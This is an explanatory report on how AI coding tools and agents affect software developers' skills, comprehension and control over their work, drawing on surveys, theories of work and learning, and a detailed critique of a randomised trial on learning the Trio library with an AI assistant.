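# AI coding tools and software developers' skill, autonomy and control over their work

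## What developers hand over to AI, and what they might lose

AI coding tools, which came into wide use after 2021, use large language models to write or change source code. Early versions completed lines that a developer had started, while current ones can carry out a whole task from a written request. Many developers now type less code and spend more of the day describing what they want, supervising the tool and reviewing its output. People who seldom write code may lose the skill or never develop it. They may also lose control over decisions in work that is still credited to them.

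### One feature, built three ways

Adding a "forgot your password?" link to a website is a small, familiar job that isn't hard but involves a fair number of decisions. The user enters an email address, and the site creates a random code (a token), stores it with an expiry time and emails a link that contains it. Whoever opens the link can set a new password. Someone has to decide how long the link works and whether it can be used more than once. They also have to decide whether the site shows when an address isn't registered, which would let an attacker find out which addresses have accounts, and whether the database holds the token itself or only a scrambled version that a thief couldn't use.

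Completion is the oldest way of getting help with this. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces it from Microsoft's IntelliSense of 1996, which looked up the names of available functions, to GitHub Copilot, previewed in June 2021, which could propose whole blocks of code. The developer opens a file and types the name of a function that will create the reset token. Copilot proposes the body, perhaps with an expiry time of one hour. She can accept it with a keystroke or keep typing. If she accepts, the tool has written many of the characters and also made a small decision, the expiry time. But she chose the file, the function and the order of the steps, and she checks each suggestion as it appears, while she is already thinking about the surrounding code.

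In chat, the developer describes a problem in words and gets back an explanation, some code, or both. She might ask why sites scramble reset tokens and then write the function herself, or she might ask for the function and paste it in. Only the second is delegation, meaning that she gives the AI system the task of writing the code. From 2023 on, editors such as Cursor put the chat next to the code, so that the model can read the project and propose edits to several files. The model then writes most of the code, while the developer decides what to request, checks code she did not write, and decides what to keep.

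A coding agent goes further, planning, editing files, running commands and testing its own work over many steps. She writes one sentence asking for password reset by email. The agent reads the project, adds a database table, changes half a dozen files, installs a package for sending mail, writes and runs tests, fixes what fails and returns a list of changes. It has written all the code and decided most of the questions above, except any she settled in her instruction. The one-hour expiry is now one line among several hundred.

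The developer's checking has changed as well. While it works, the agent may ask her permission to run a command or open a file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) treat action approval, the developer's decision to allow such a step, as a separate job from code review, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. A developer can review every line carefully and still approve commands without checking them.

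These ways of working overlap. *Survey Questions*, from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, lists four modes: completion, chat, agents and a "collaborative" mode for broad, coordinated changes. Copilot began as a completion tool and now also works as an agent.

The choice of tool also doesn't determine how closely a developer reads the code. "Vibe coding", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025, means describing what one wants and judging the result by running it, without reading the code. Michels and colleagues follow the programmer Simon Willison, who says a developer is not vibe coding if she has reviewed, tested and understood all the code, even if a model wrote every line. A developer who uses agents may therefore be vibe coding or not. Michels and colleagues place Peter Steinberger at the hands-off extreme because he described running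 about a hundred agents at once on one codebase without stopping to read what they produced. He later joined OpenAI, and Michels and colleagues advise keeping that in mind when reading his later accounts.

### How much developers hand over

In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents used AI agents at work. By late April 2026 the figure was 59%, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), and most of the growth came from daily use, which rose from 14% to 37%. The April survey had only 1,100 respondents, and the share who used no AI tools at all also rose, from 14% to 21%. That rise probably reflects a different mix of respondents rather than a real retreat from AI, since the programming-tool company JetBrains (2026) found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026.

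Larger surveys since then point the same way, though their figures differ. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, weighted to match the world's developer population. Of these, 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Three months of growth can hardly explain the whole gap from the 59% in Stack Overflow's April survey. Job titles do not explain it either, because the figure for full-stack developers in that survey was also 59%. Respondents may differ in what they count as an agent, and the two companies reach different people. Stack Overflow (2026) then collected 30,903 responses for its next annual survey and put the question differently again. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users, rather than of all respondents, use coding agents.

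Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds two cautions about the Stack Overflow series. Respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing Stack Overflow's promotion, and the wording of the question on AI use changed in 2026. The rise in AI use is not in doubt, but any single percentage is a rough estimate.

A developer who uses an agent once a week may still write nearly all their code by hand, so the share of code that AI writes matters more here than how often developers use it. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that, on average, about 47% of developers' code in the previous month came entirely from agents, 38% was written with some AI assistance and 27% was written entirely by hand. (The sum exceeds 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints.) The shares vary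 widely between developers. One in five writes no code without AI, and about 22% get over four-fifths of their code from agents, while nearly a quarter still write most of theirs by hand. Senior developers hand over more than juniors do, and they have the most skill to lose, though they are presumably also the best able to check the agents' code.

The figures above are people's own estimates, and they measure code rather than decisions. Developers still set some limits on AI. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely unsupervised, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. In the annual survey, AI users mostly generated code in areas they already knew (67%) or fixed bugs (61%); only 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. When asked about trust, 48% said they trust the output when they can easily verify it, which was the most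 common answer. This depends on their competence, because developers can easily verify only what they know how to judge.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the Substack writer foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the model's chance of success falls to a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

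METR has had to keep adding harder tasks to test new models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, which was becoming too short. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

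Building a password reset takes a competent developer far less than 27 hours, so it is well within that range. The figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent runs, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. The tasks also have answers that someone can check. A test can establish that a reset link works once and then stops working, but deciding whether the link should last one hour on a hospital's staff portal requires judgement about the hospital. As tasks get longer, more of these judgements can accumulate before a person next checks the work.

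### Losing a skill, never gaining it, not knowing the code

The usual word for the danger is deskilling. It can mean that workers lose skill when technology takes over their tasks, or that an employer redesigns a job so that it needs less skill. Harry Braverman made the second meaning famous in 1974. A job can get simpler without the person in it losing any skill. For individual developers, the word also covers three different problems.

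Suppose an experienced developer has built password resets by hand several times. She delegates such work to AI for two years, then has to build one for a client that forbids AI tools. If she makes mistakes she would not have made before, she has suffered skill atrophy, the decline of an existing ability through lack of practice. Showing this requires some record of what she could do earlier.

Her colleague is eight months into his first job and has shipped three password resets without writing any of them himself. His skills cannot atrophy because he never had them, so the problem in his case is skill formation, meaning whether he is acquiring an ability he did not have. Almost any beginner improves in eight months, so it is more useful to compare him with a similar beginner who did more of the writing than with his own past.

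Then, one night, customers report that their reset links have stopped working, and somebody has to find out why. That takes code comprehension, which is knowing what a particular piece of code contains, what it does and what would happen if it changed. The veteran may be no better off here than the beginner if she merged the agent's several hundred lines without reading them. She has lost no skill, but she does not know this code. She could probably learn it in a few hours of reading. The beginner might learn much less in the same time, because reading code well is a skill he may not have developed.

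So the problems are connected, but evidence of one is not evidence of another. A low score on a quiz about code that an agent wrote an hour ago does not show that a developer's skills have declined. An expert who writes code by hand as well as ever may still be responsible for a system she does not understand.

Developers could get worse at writing functions from memory but better at specifying, testing and reviewing, and some would gladly accept that trade. Among those learning something new, 79% told Stack Overflow that they wanted better AI skills, while 52% were learning new coding skills. Whether the trade is a good one depends on whether developers can still review code well after they stop writing it, and much of the disagreement about deskilling in software is over this question.

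### Agency, and the feeling of being in charge

A developer's sense of competence is her belief about her own ability, which can be too high or too low. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. They also cite a study of experienced open-source developers who thought AI tools had sped them up when they had taken 19% longer. Both studies used earlier tools, and the speed result in particular may not hold for current agents, but they show that developers' beliefs about their work can differ from measured results. Junior developers interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) described impostor syndrome and little feeling of accomplishment. These feelings are harmful, but they do not establish that the developers lacked ability.

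A sense of autonomy is the feeling of being free to direct one's own work, whereas agency is a fact about how the work is arranged. Feng and colleagues ask who has the authority to decide at each stage of a task, and who is answerable for the reasons. From here on, this report will say that a developer has agency when she has the power to make the decisions in the work and can answer for the reasons behind them.

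To control her work, a developer needs both authority over it and the ability to give reasons for it. Suppose a manager requires a team to use agents and ship by Friday, and one developer's name goes on the password reset feature. She will answer for the feature, but she had little authority over how it was made. Now suppose she had full authority but left everything to the agent. If a security auditor asks why the reset link lasts an hour, she can say that the agent chose that number, but she can't give a reason for it. She could have changed it at any time if she had noticed it, and she may have felt free and enjoyed the work throughout.

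Agency depends on comprehension here, because developers cannot give reasons for choices they do not know about. Meaningful human control, the standard that employers' safeguards have to meet, also requires the authority, understanding, time and means to change, refuse or undo what the AI system does. A permission prompt gives developers the means to refuse a command, but not the time to think about it or the knowledge of what it would do.

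### What each kind of evidence could settle

Theories of work and learning can explain why a skill might fade and under what conditions, but they don't measure how much it fades. A controlled experiment is the strongest design for measuring the size of an effect. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and then test everyone without it, so that they can attribute a difference in scores to AI use. This works well for skill formation and comprehension, where effects can appear within hours, but poorly for atrophy, because few employers would let a researcher ban half the staff from AI for a year.

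Before-and-after comparisons follow the same people for longer, so they come closer to measuring whether skills atrophy. Their weakness is that other things change over the same months, including the tools, the projects and who stays.

Interviews and observed tasks are hard to replace for studying agency, because a researcher can watch a developer accept a plan and ask her why. Twenty such conversations can show how developers gradually lose authority, but not how often this happens across the profession. Surveys of thousands of developers can measure how common a worry or habit is, to the extent that people report it accurately, but they cannot test skill. Usage records from the tools show what developers did, such as how often they interrupted an agent or approved its commands automatically. However, an approval after two seconds looks the same in the log whether the developer understood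 the command at a glance or never read it.

Employment data are only indirect evidence of how developers build skill. If firms hire fewer juniors, fewer people get the practice they need to become senior developers, but hiring also falls for reasons unrelated to AI. Company and project rules show what an organisation demands of its developers. A project can require contributors to understand every line they submit, but it can only find out whether they do by asking them about the code.

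## What theories of work and learning predict

### Who plans and who carries out

Harry Braverman blamed deskilling on employers rather than machines. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) starts with the craft worker, who decides how to make a thing and then makes it. Such a worker is hard to replace or hurry because the manager doesn't know how to do the job. So management studies the job, takes over the planning and leaves the worker a series of simple steps. Braverman called this the separation of conception and execution. It lets an employer set the pace and hire lower-paid workers.

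Braverman thought computing was going the same way. The Next Layer's review of his book, also titled *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, quotes his list of the ranks into which employers had sorted computer work, each with its own pay. Systems managers and analysts were at the top, followed by programmers, then console and key punch operators, and so on down to the stock room.

Most later commentary on Braverman was hostile. Cohen summarises the usual complaint in *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, which is that Braverman described managerial control as one overwhelming trend and ignored workers' resistance. Woodcock, Briley and colleagues (2026) answer in *Braverman and Class Composition* that he did describe workers' hostility as a "subterranean stream" that surfaces when conditions allow, though they concede that he never developed the idea.

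Burawoy argues in *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory* that Braverman's theory holds everywhere only if employers always want to take planning away from workers, have the power to do it, and profit from it. At times employers have not wanted to, have been unable to, or have found that it caused more trouble than it was worth. Shop-floor workers kept more control in Britain, where unions were already strong when mechanisation arrived, than in the United States, where the machines came first. Burawoy also doubts that early capitalism was the paradise of craft work from which Braverman measured the decline.

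Braverman's theory implies that firms adopting coding agents will tend to have a few senior people write the specifications and leave everyone else to approve what the agents produce. Design decisions should then gather in a smaller group, and the other jobs should go to people with less training and lower pay. Agents could instead reverse the division of labour he described, since a developer who uses one can plan the work and leave the machine to carry it out. If ordinary developers end up deciding more than they did before, that would count against his theory.

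### The forecast that failed in the 1970s

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied Braverman's argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He named three developments that made programming easier to reduce to routine work: high-level languages, which replaced machine instructions with code closer to algebra or English; "canned" programs, which were bought ready-made; and structured programming, which restricts code to a few standard patterns for loops and choices. He regarded structured programming as the main part of management's effort to make the work routine.

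Kraft was right about what many managers wanted. In *Software as Labor Process*, Ensmenger and Aspray describe General Electric's G-WIZ compiler, which the company said would let managers do their own programming. IBM advertised its language PL/1 with "Susie Meyers", a young woman in a miniskirt with no programming experience. But they argue that Kraft mistook these hopes for what was actually happening. Many companies accepted that programming was creative work and tried to balance control with freedom.

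Communications of the ACM's *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering* compares Kraft's forecasts with what followed. Kraft expected programming to become more fragmented, but the systems grew more complex instead. He expected managers to bring maintenance under control, and they never did. He thought the locked computer room, where operators ran the programmers' jobs for them, would separate "head" from "hand", but everyone later got their own computer. The column adds that structured programming has largely disappeared, at least as an idea. That concedes too much to its critics, because its loops and conditionals are now so ordinary that programmers no longer give them a special name. The technique Kraft feared most became standard and programming remained skilled work, which is stronger evidence against his theory than if the technique had died out.

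Kraft's forecast failed during a long shortage of programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray cite a 1967 study that counted 100,000 programmers in the United States and an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Programmers who disliked strict controls could and did leave. Burawoy's argument implies that deskilling would fail in such conditions, so the failure of Kraft's forecast is weak evidence of what employers would do if AI ended the shortage.

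An older case bears more directly on agents. In the late 1940s Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided programming into six steps. A "planner", usually a male scientist, was to do the first five, from the mathematics to the analysis of how the program would run. A "coder", almost always a woman on the ENIAC computer project, would write the result out for the machine. The division didn't last. Coders had to go back over the analysis to finish the coding, and some scientists ended up leaving them most or all of the work. Writing the code involved planning, and if it still does, a developer who hands the writing to an agent also hands over some of the planning, intentionally or not.

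### Watching the machine, then rescuing it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of process plants and flight decks automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth moves, whereas a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice, yet he has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and he needs to be better than average. His knowledge of the process also suffers, because people recall well what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant,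 which operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to pick up.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator is supposed to judge those decisions.

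Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills. Software now has the same two groups: developers who learned to program before coding agents existed and beginners who started afterward.

Bainbridge's argument about diagnosis should apply to software development, but not all of her analysis does. Developers often have more time than a pilot in an emergency, because they can restore yesterday's version and read for several hours. Reading a code change is also unlike watching a steady dial, so the half-hour limit on attention may not apply. To test the argument about diagnosis, researchers could give equally experienced developers a fault in unfamiliar code, without AI, and compare those who still write code with those who mostly supervise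 agents. The supervisors should do worse, and the gap should be widest for those whose agents fail least often, since they get the least practice at stepping in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

### The program in the programmer's head

Bainbridge's operator at least had a plant that somebody understood. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur asked what understanding a program consists of. The main product of programming, according to Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, is a "theory" that the programmers hold, and the code and its documentation come second. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. To have a theory of something in this sense is to be able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it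 and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things:

- explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world;
- say why each part is the way it is;
- work out how to change the program when the world demands something new.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and received the full code with notes, written discussions of the design, and A's personal advice. B's programmers were capable and motivated, but in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored what the existing structure could do, although the documents discussed it at length. Each time, Group A immediately saw the problem and found a simple solution within the structure. Later, other programmers took over B's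 compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original design was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running for years, but its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur held that a new team cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone and would usually do better to throw the code away and start again.

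That last claim is too strong. Programmers do take over abandoned code, with some difficulty, and Naur's evidence was a couple of cases he had seen or heard about at first hand. An AI system can also answer questions about code at any hour, which no document could do in 1985. But if nobody decided that a password-reset link should last an hour, the system can't recover the reason, because there wasn't one. By Naur's definition, a program that an agent designed and no person understood would already be dead when it shipped.

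Naur's theory gives no special value to typing code, so a developer who settles the design herself and has an agent fill in the functions may understand the program as well as if she had written every line. A test of the theory would compare developers who design a program before an agent writes it with developers who delegate the whole job and then read the agent's documentation. Some weeks later, both groups would get the same request for a change. If Naur is right, the second group will more often add patches that work but conflict with the design, because they understand the code less well rather than because their skills have atrophied.

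### Feeling free and feeling capable

Bainbridge mentions a plant where managers had to be present through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators evidently wanted something from the work besides the output. Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, suggests what that might be. It holds that people have three psychological needs, and that they work willingly and feel well doing it when the work meets those needs. The first is autonomy, the sense of acting by choice or for reasons one agrees with, which doesn't require working alone. The second is competence, the sense of being effective at something that takes effort. The third is relatedness, the sense of being connected to other people and mattering to them.

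AI use can increase a developer's sense of autonomy, competence or connection to colleagues while reducing another of the three. A developer who hands an agent the dull parts of a feature gains more control over how she spends her time. If the agent then quickly solves the part she had been looking forward to, she may feel less competent, even if the result is good. A beginner who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague avoids looking foolish and may get a better answer, but he talks to his colleague less.

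How a developer uses AI should therefore matter more than whether she uses it. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (Valovy, 2025), a dissertation based on 200 experimental participants and 46 interviewees, found that the mode of AI help (co-pilot, co-navigator or agent) was crucial to whether programming met these needs. Matching roles to personality raised intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work for its own sake, by an average of 23% among professionals and by up to 65% among undergraduates. These gains come from matching people to roles, so they don't measure how AI itself affects motivation.

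The theory predicts that developers who decide when to use an agent will report more autonomy than those who follow a manager's rule, even if both groups use the same agent for the same share of their work. It predicts nothing about their skills, but it implies that a survey could find that developers feel both freer and less sure of their ability.

### Learning from difficulty and from real work

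None of this explains how a beginner becomes skilled. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) applies three theories of learning to junior developers.

Manu Kapur's term "productive failure" refers to the finding that learners understand and apply concepts better when they struggle with an unfamiliar problem and fail before being taught than when they are taught first. The failed attempts help them notice which features of the problem matter, but they still need the instruction afterward.

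Robert Bjork's "desirable difficulties" are conditions that make practice slower or more error-prone but help people remember what they learned and apply it elsewhere. Examples include spreading practice over several days and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. Smooth early progress often means that the learner has learned the material only superficially. But many difficulties don't help people learn. A beginner who spends a day on a broken installation learns very little from it, and an AI tool that fixes the installation may leave them more time to learn.

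Together these two ideas predict that beginners who delegate to the AI will do as well as others, or better, while they have it, but worse on a later test without it. Beginners who try first and then ask the AI to explain should lose little or nothing. A randomised trial in which developers learned Trio, a Python library, comes close to testing these predictions.

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger studied learning as something that happens between people. In their account, newcomers to a trade join as recognised members and start with real but small, low-stakes jobs. They learn by doing, watching and gradually taking on responsibility as they move towards the central work. Lave and Wenger called this legitimate peripheral participation, and it is essentially apprenticeship without a formal course. It resembles Naur's view that a new programmer acquires the theory of a program only by working closely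 with people who already have it.

Even juniors who never use AI lose out if seniors give minor bug fixes to agents. Yu and Moon's interviewees in South Korea describe seniors doing this. The theory could be tested by comparing juniors who use AI to the same extent, but whose teams either save small real tasks for them or give those tasks to agents. If the theory is right, the juniors who get these tasks should be able to take charge of part of the system sooner.

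### What compilers did to programmers

Programmers have lost skills to automation before, and few of them regret it. Ensmenger and Aspray recount how programmers in the 1950s positioned each instruction on a spinning memory drum so that it would pass the read head just when the machine needed it. Many machines had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so programmers worked out by hand how to keep every number within a fixed range. This work took great skill, but high-level languages and compilers made it unnecessary for most programmers. Libraries later replaced many routines that programmers used to write themselves.

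According to Communications of the ACM, this left programmers free to think about the problem instead of the machine. Edsger Dijkstra, who had a stake in the argument as a founder of structured programming, made much the same point in *A book review* (1978), a scathing review of Kraft's book. He wrote that machines had taken over the clerical, routine part of programming and left the rest to people. Society also wanted more ambitious software, he argued, so the profession needed more intellectual sophistication than before. If older programmers with little formal training struggled, it was because the work had become too hard for them.

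On this view, writing functions by hand is a skill that no longer matters, just as placing instructions on drum memory no longer mattered by 1975. A test that finds developers getting worse at it measures a real but unimportant decline. Every earlier tool that was supposed to replace programmers left them with harder and more interesting problems, and the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks AI coding tools are different.

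Developers can surely let some skills go. Remembering the exact name of a library function, or the syntax of a language they use twice a year, matters little when a tool supplies it instantly.

Compilers and coding agents take different kinds of input. Source code has a defined meaning, so the programmer has already decided what the program will do by the time the compiler runs. A request in English for a password reset feature leaves open when the reset link expires, and the agent fills in that detail. Greater reliability doesn't remove this difference, because even a flawless agent would have to choose an expiry time or ask for one.

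Programmers rarely read what a compiler produces. When a program misbehaves, they look for the mistake in their own source code, and it is nearly always there. Agents are far less dependable, and developers are expected to review the code that agents write. Developers may need the same skill for reviewing that they stop using when they delegate, which was never true of placing instructions on drum memory. Libraries are a closer comparison, since most developers use them without reading their code. But a popular library has maintainers who are responsible for it and thousands of users who run into its faults, while code an agent has just written has only one user.

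Programmers keep the source code they give a compiler and can compile it again at any time. Teams that use agents generally keep the code the agent produces but discard the request, so whoever changes the code next has to start from text that nobody on the team wrote.

Better agents and better automatic checks could make reading the code unnecessary for more and more tasks. The analogy would then fit better, but Bainbridge's problem would get worse, because failures would be rare and the people called to fix them would be out of practice.

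The optimists' view that agents are like compilers can also be tested. If it is right, developers who have delegated coding for years will still review code and find faults as well as they used to, even if they have become worse at writing it. If their reviewing has declined too, the analogy fails for the skill employers are relying on.

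## A randomised trial of learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the prediction that delegating work to AI hampers learning. They asked 52 Python programmers to learn a library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant while they worked, and then everyone took a quiz without one. Shen did the research as a fellow at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Tamkin works there.

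### The tasks and the quiz

The library, Trio, is for asynchronous programming, in which a program carries on with other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a server. The first task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. In Trio, a programmer does this by opening a "nursery", a block of code that runs several functions side by side and doesn't end until all of them have finished. Newcomers often call an asynchronous function without the keyword "await", so it never runs and Python prints a warning. They also often put brackets after a function's name when they pass it to the nursery, which causes an error because the nursery needs the function itself to start it. The second task was to write a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

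Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to each group. Everyone had written instructions, some starter code, web search and up to 35 minutes for both tasks. The AI group also had a chat assistant beside the editor. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could see the participant's code and write a full solution to either task on request. Everyone was instructed to work as fast as they could, though Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that participants knew a quiz was coming.

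The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. Some were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails with an unhandled error. Others tested code reading by asking when each task in a piece of code would start and finish. The debugging questions showed faulty code, such as an incorrectly opened nursery. Shen and Tamkin chose these three skills because people need them to supervise code that AI writes. They left out code writing because they considered syntax errors easy to fix with a web search or an AI query, so the trial doesn't show whether the AI users could have written Trio code on their own.

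### How large the gap was

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). If AI had no effect on speed, a difference at least that large would still occur about two times in five. The trial may understate the time saved, because everyone with AI finished the second task within the 35-minute limit but four of the 26 people without AI did not, and it is unknown how much longer they would have needed.

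Shen and Tamkin report a 17% loss in quiz score, which doesn't match the underlying scores. They report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 between the two averages, which is 15.4%. 17% isn't the relative drop either, since 50 is about a quarter less than 67. In Anthropic's published chart, the group without AI scored about 65%, which fits a gap of 4.15 points, so the mistake is probably in the 67%. The arithmetic below therefore uses a gap of 15 percentage points.

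Whether a 15-point gap is large depends on how much individual scores vary. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Here d was 0.738, so the gap was about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of the AI users, but a randomly chosen AI user would still outscore a randomly chosen person without AI about three times in ten.

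The p-value for the quiz was 0.010. If AI made no difference, a random split of the participants would produce a gap at least this large only about once in a hundred tries. This is good evidence of some effect, but the size of the effect is much less certain. With 26 people in each group, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. Few employers would notice a difference at the low end of that range. Adjusting for how quickly people had completed a warm-up exercise hardly changed the estimate (d = 0.725).

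The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and averages from 14 questions split three ways are unreliable, but they offer a plausible explanation. Both groups read plenty of Trio code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors (a median of three per participant, against one in the AI group). Of the twelve people who met no errors, ten were using AI. Participants had to understand how Trio works to get past some of these errors, such as the function that never runs, and the quiz covered the same ideas. This fits the theory of productive failure. However, the trial didn't vary the number of errors independently of AI, so it can't show that participants learned more because of the errors.

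People without AI also reported learning more, and here their impression matched the quiz results. One AI user wrote afterwards that they "got lazy" and had not read the introduction to Trio as closely as they otherwise would have. Another was surprised not to have learned anything deeper about "start_soon", the basic command for launching a function in a nursery.

### Six ways of using the assistant

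The AI users behaved very differently from one another. Of the 25 whose screen recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation and 16 asked for code. Shen and Tamkin used the recordings to sort 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns, by what they asked, how often they asked and how long they spent coding.

| Pattern | What the participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
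|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive AI reliance | Asked one or two questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
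| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the average for people who had no AI. The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, a news report on the trial, concludes that how people use the tool matters more than whether they use it.

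The trial can't establish that the way people used the assistant caused the differences in their scores, because they chose how to use it. A strong programmer who already half understands asynchronous code can ask only about concepts, and would probably have scored well with no assistant. Someone who is confused is more likely to ask for the code, and someone whose program keeps failing is more likely to ask for another fix. Their confusion may explain both the pattern of use and the low score. The four people who gradually came to rely on the assistant had started by asking questions, much like the conceptual group. They may have learned less because they handed over the second task, or they may have handed it over because they no longer understood what they were doing.

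Comparing the high scorers with the group that had no AI is misleading for the same reason. The stronger half of one class will usually score above the average of another class, even if both had the same teacher. A fair comparison would match the people who asked about concepts with those in the no-AI group who would have done the same if they had had an assistant, but nobody can tell who they were.

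The groups are also tiny. The 86% is an average of two people, and if one of them had scored 26 points lower, the average would have been 73% and attracted little attention. Anthropic acknowledges that it draws no causal link between the patterns and learning in this part of the study.

Among the AI users, nine pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it by hand. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference between the two groups' quiz scores. This fits Naur's view, but the participants again chose their own method, so the comparison was not randomised.

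*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues that randomised the way about a thousand high-school students used AI to practise mathematics. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some had no AI. Compared with the group without AI, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on an exam they took unaided. Students with the hints did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam, though a small loss may still exist. The trial gives some causal support to the idea behind the six patterns, but the evidence comes from school mathematics.

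### Whether the comparison was fair

The harshest critique of the trial, a blog post titled *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, argues that the people without AI had to work under a stressful time limit in an unfamiliar browser-based editor, apparently with no code completion. On this view, the trial compared having tools with not having them and supports no conclusion about AI and learning.

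That goes too far, because stress and poor tools should have made it harder for the group without AI to learn Trio, yet its members scored higher. However, many editors flag mistakes as the programmer types, so people who use them meet fewer errors when they run the code. If the group without AI learned from its errors, part of its advantage may have come from the bare editor, and developers who code by hand with their normal tools might learn less than it did.

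The software engineer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects mainly to the finding on speed. Half the AI users spent time retyping the assistant's code, and he calculates that the AI group was 25% faster without them. Removing people from only one group undoes the randomisation, so his estimate is not sound either, but developers who use agents have no reason to retype code. He also wonders why Shen and Tamkin chose a model as old as GPT-4o. A better model might have helped the four people who kept asking for fixes without making progress. It would have changed little for those who asked for the whole solution, since GPT-4o could already supply it.

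Goedecke also argues that developers who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. The trial's figures suggest otherwise. If the quiz score is a rough measure of learning, the AI users learned about 77% as much as the others, so they would have needed to complete about 1.3 times as many tasks in the same time to keep up. The two minutes they saved would have allowed only about 1.1 times as many. Agents can save far more time, so developers who use them could learn more overall, provided that the extra tasks teach something new and that developers don't learn even less from each one.

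### Who took part

Shen and Tamkin report that 29 of the 52 participants had been coding for seven years or more, and only four for three years or less. Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", and The Next Web repeats the phrase under a headline about juniors who never learn to debug. Those years of coding may include study and hobby projects, so some of the 29 could well hold junior jobs, but they were not beginners at programming. The trial measured how people who can already program learn something new, so it can't show what happens to somebody who learns to program with AI from the start.

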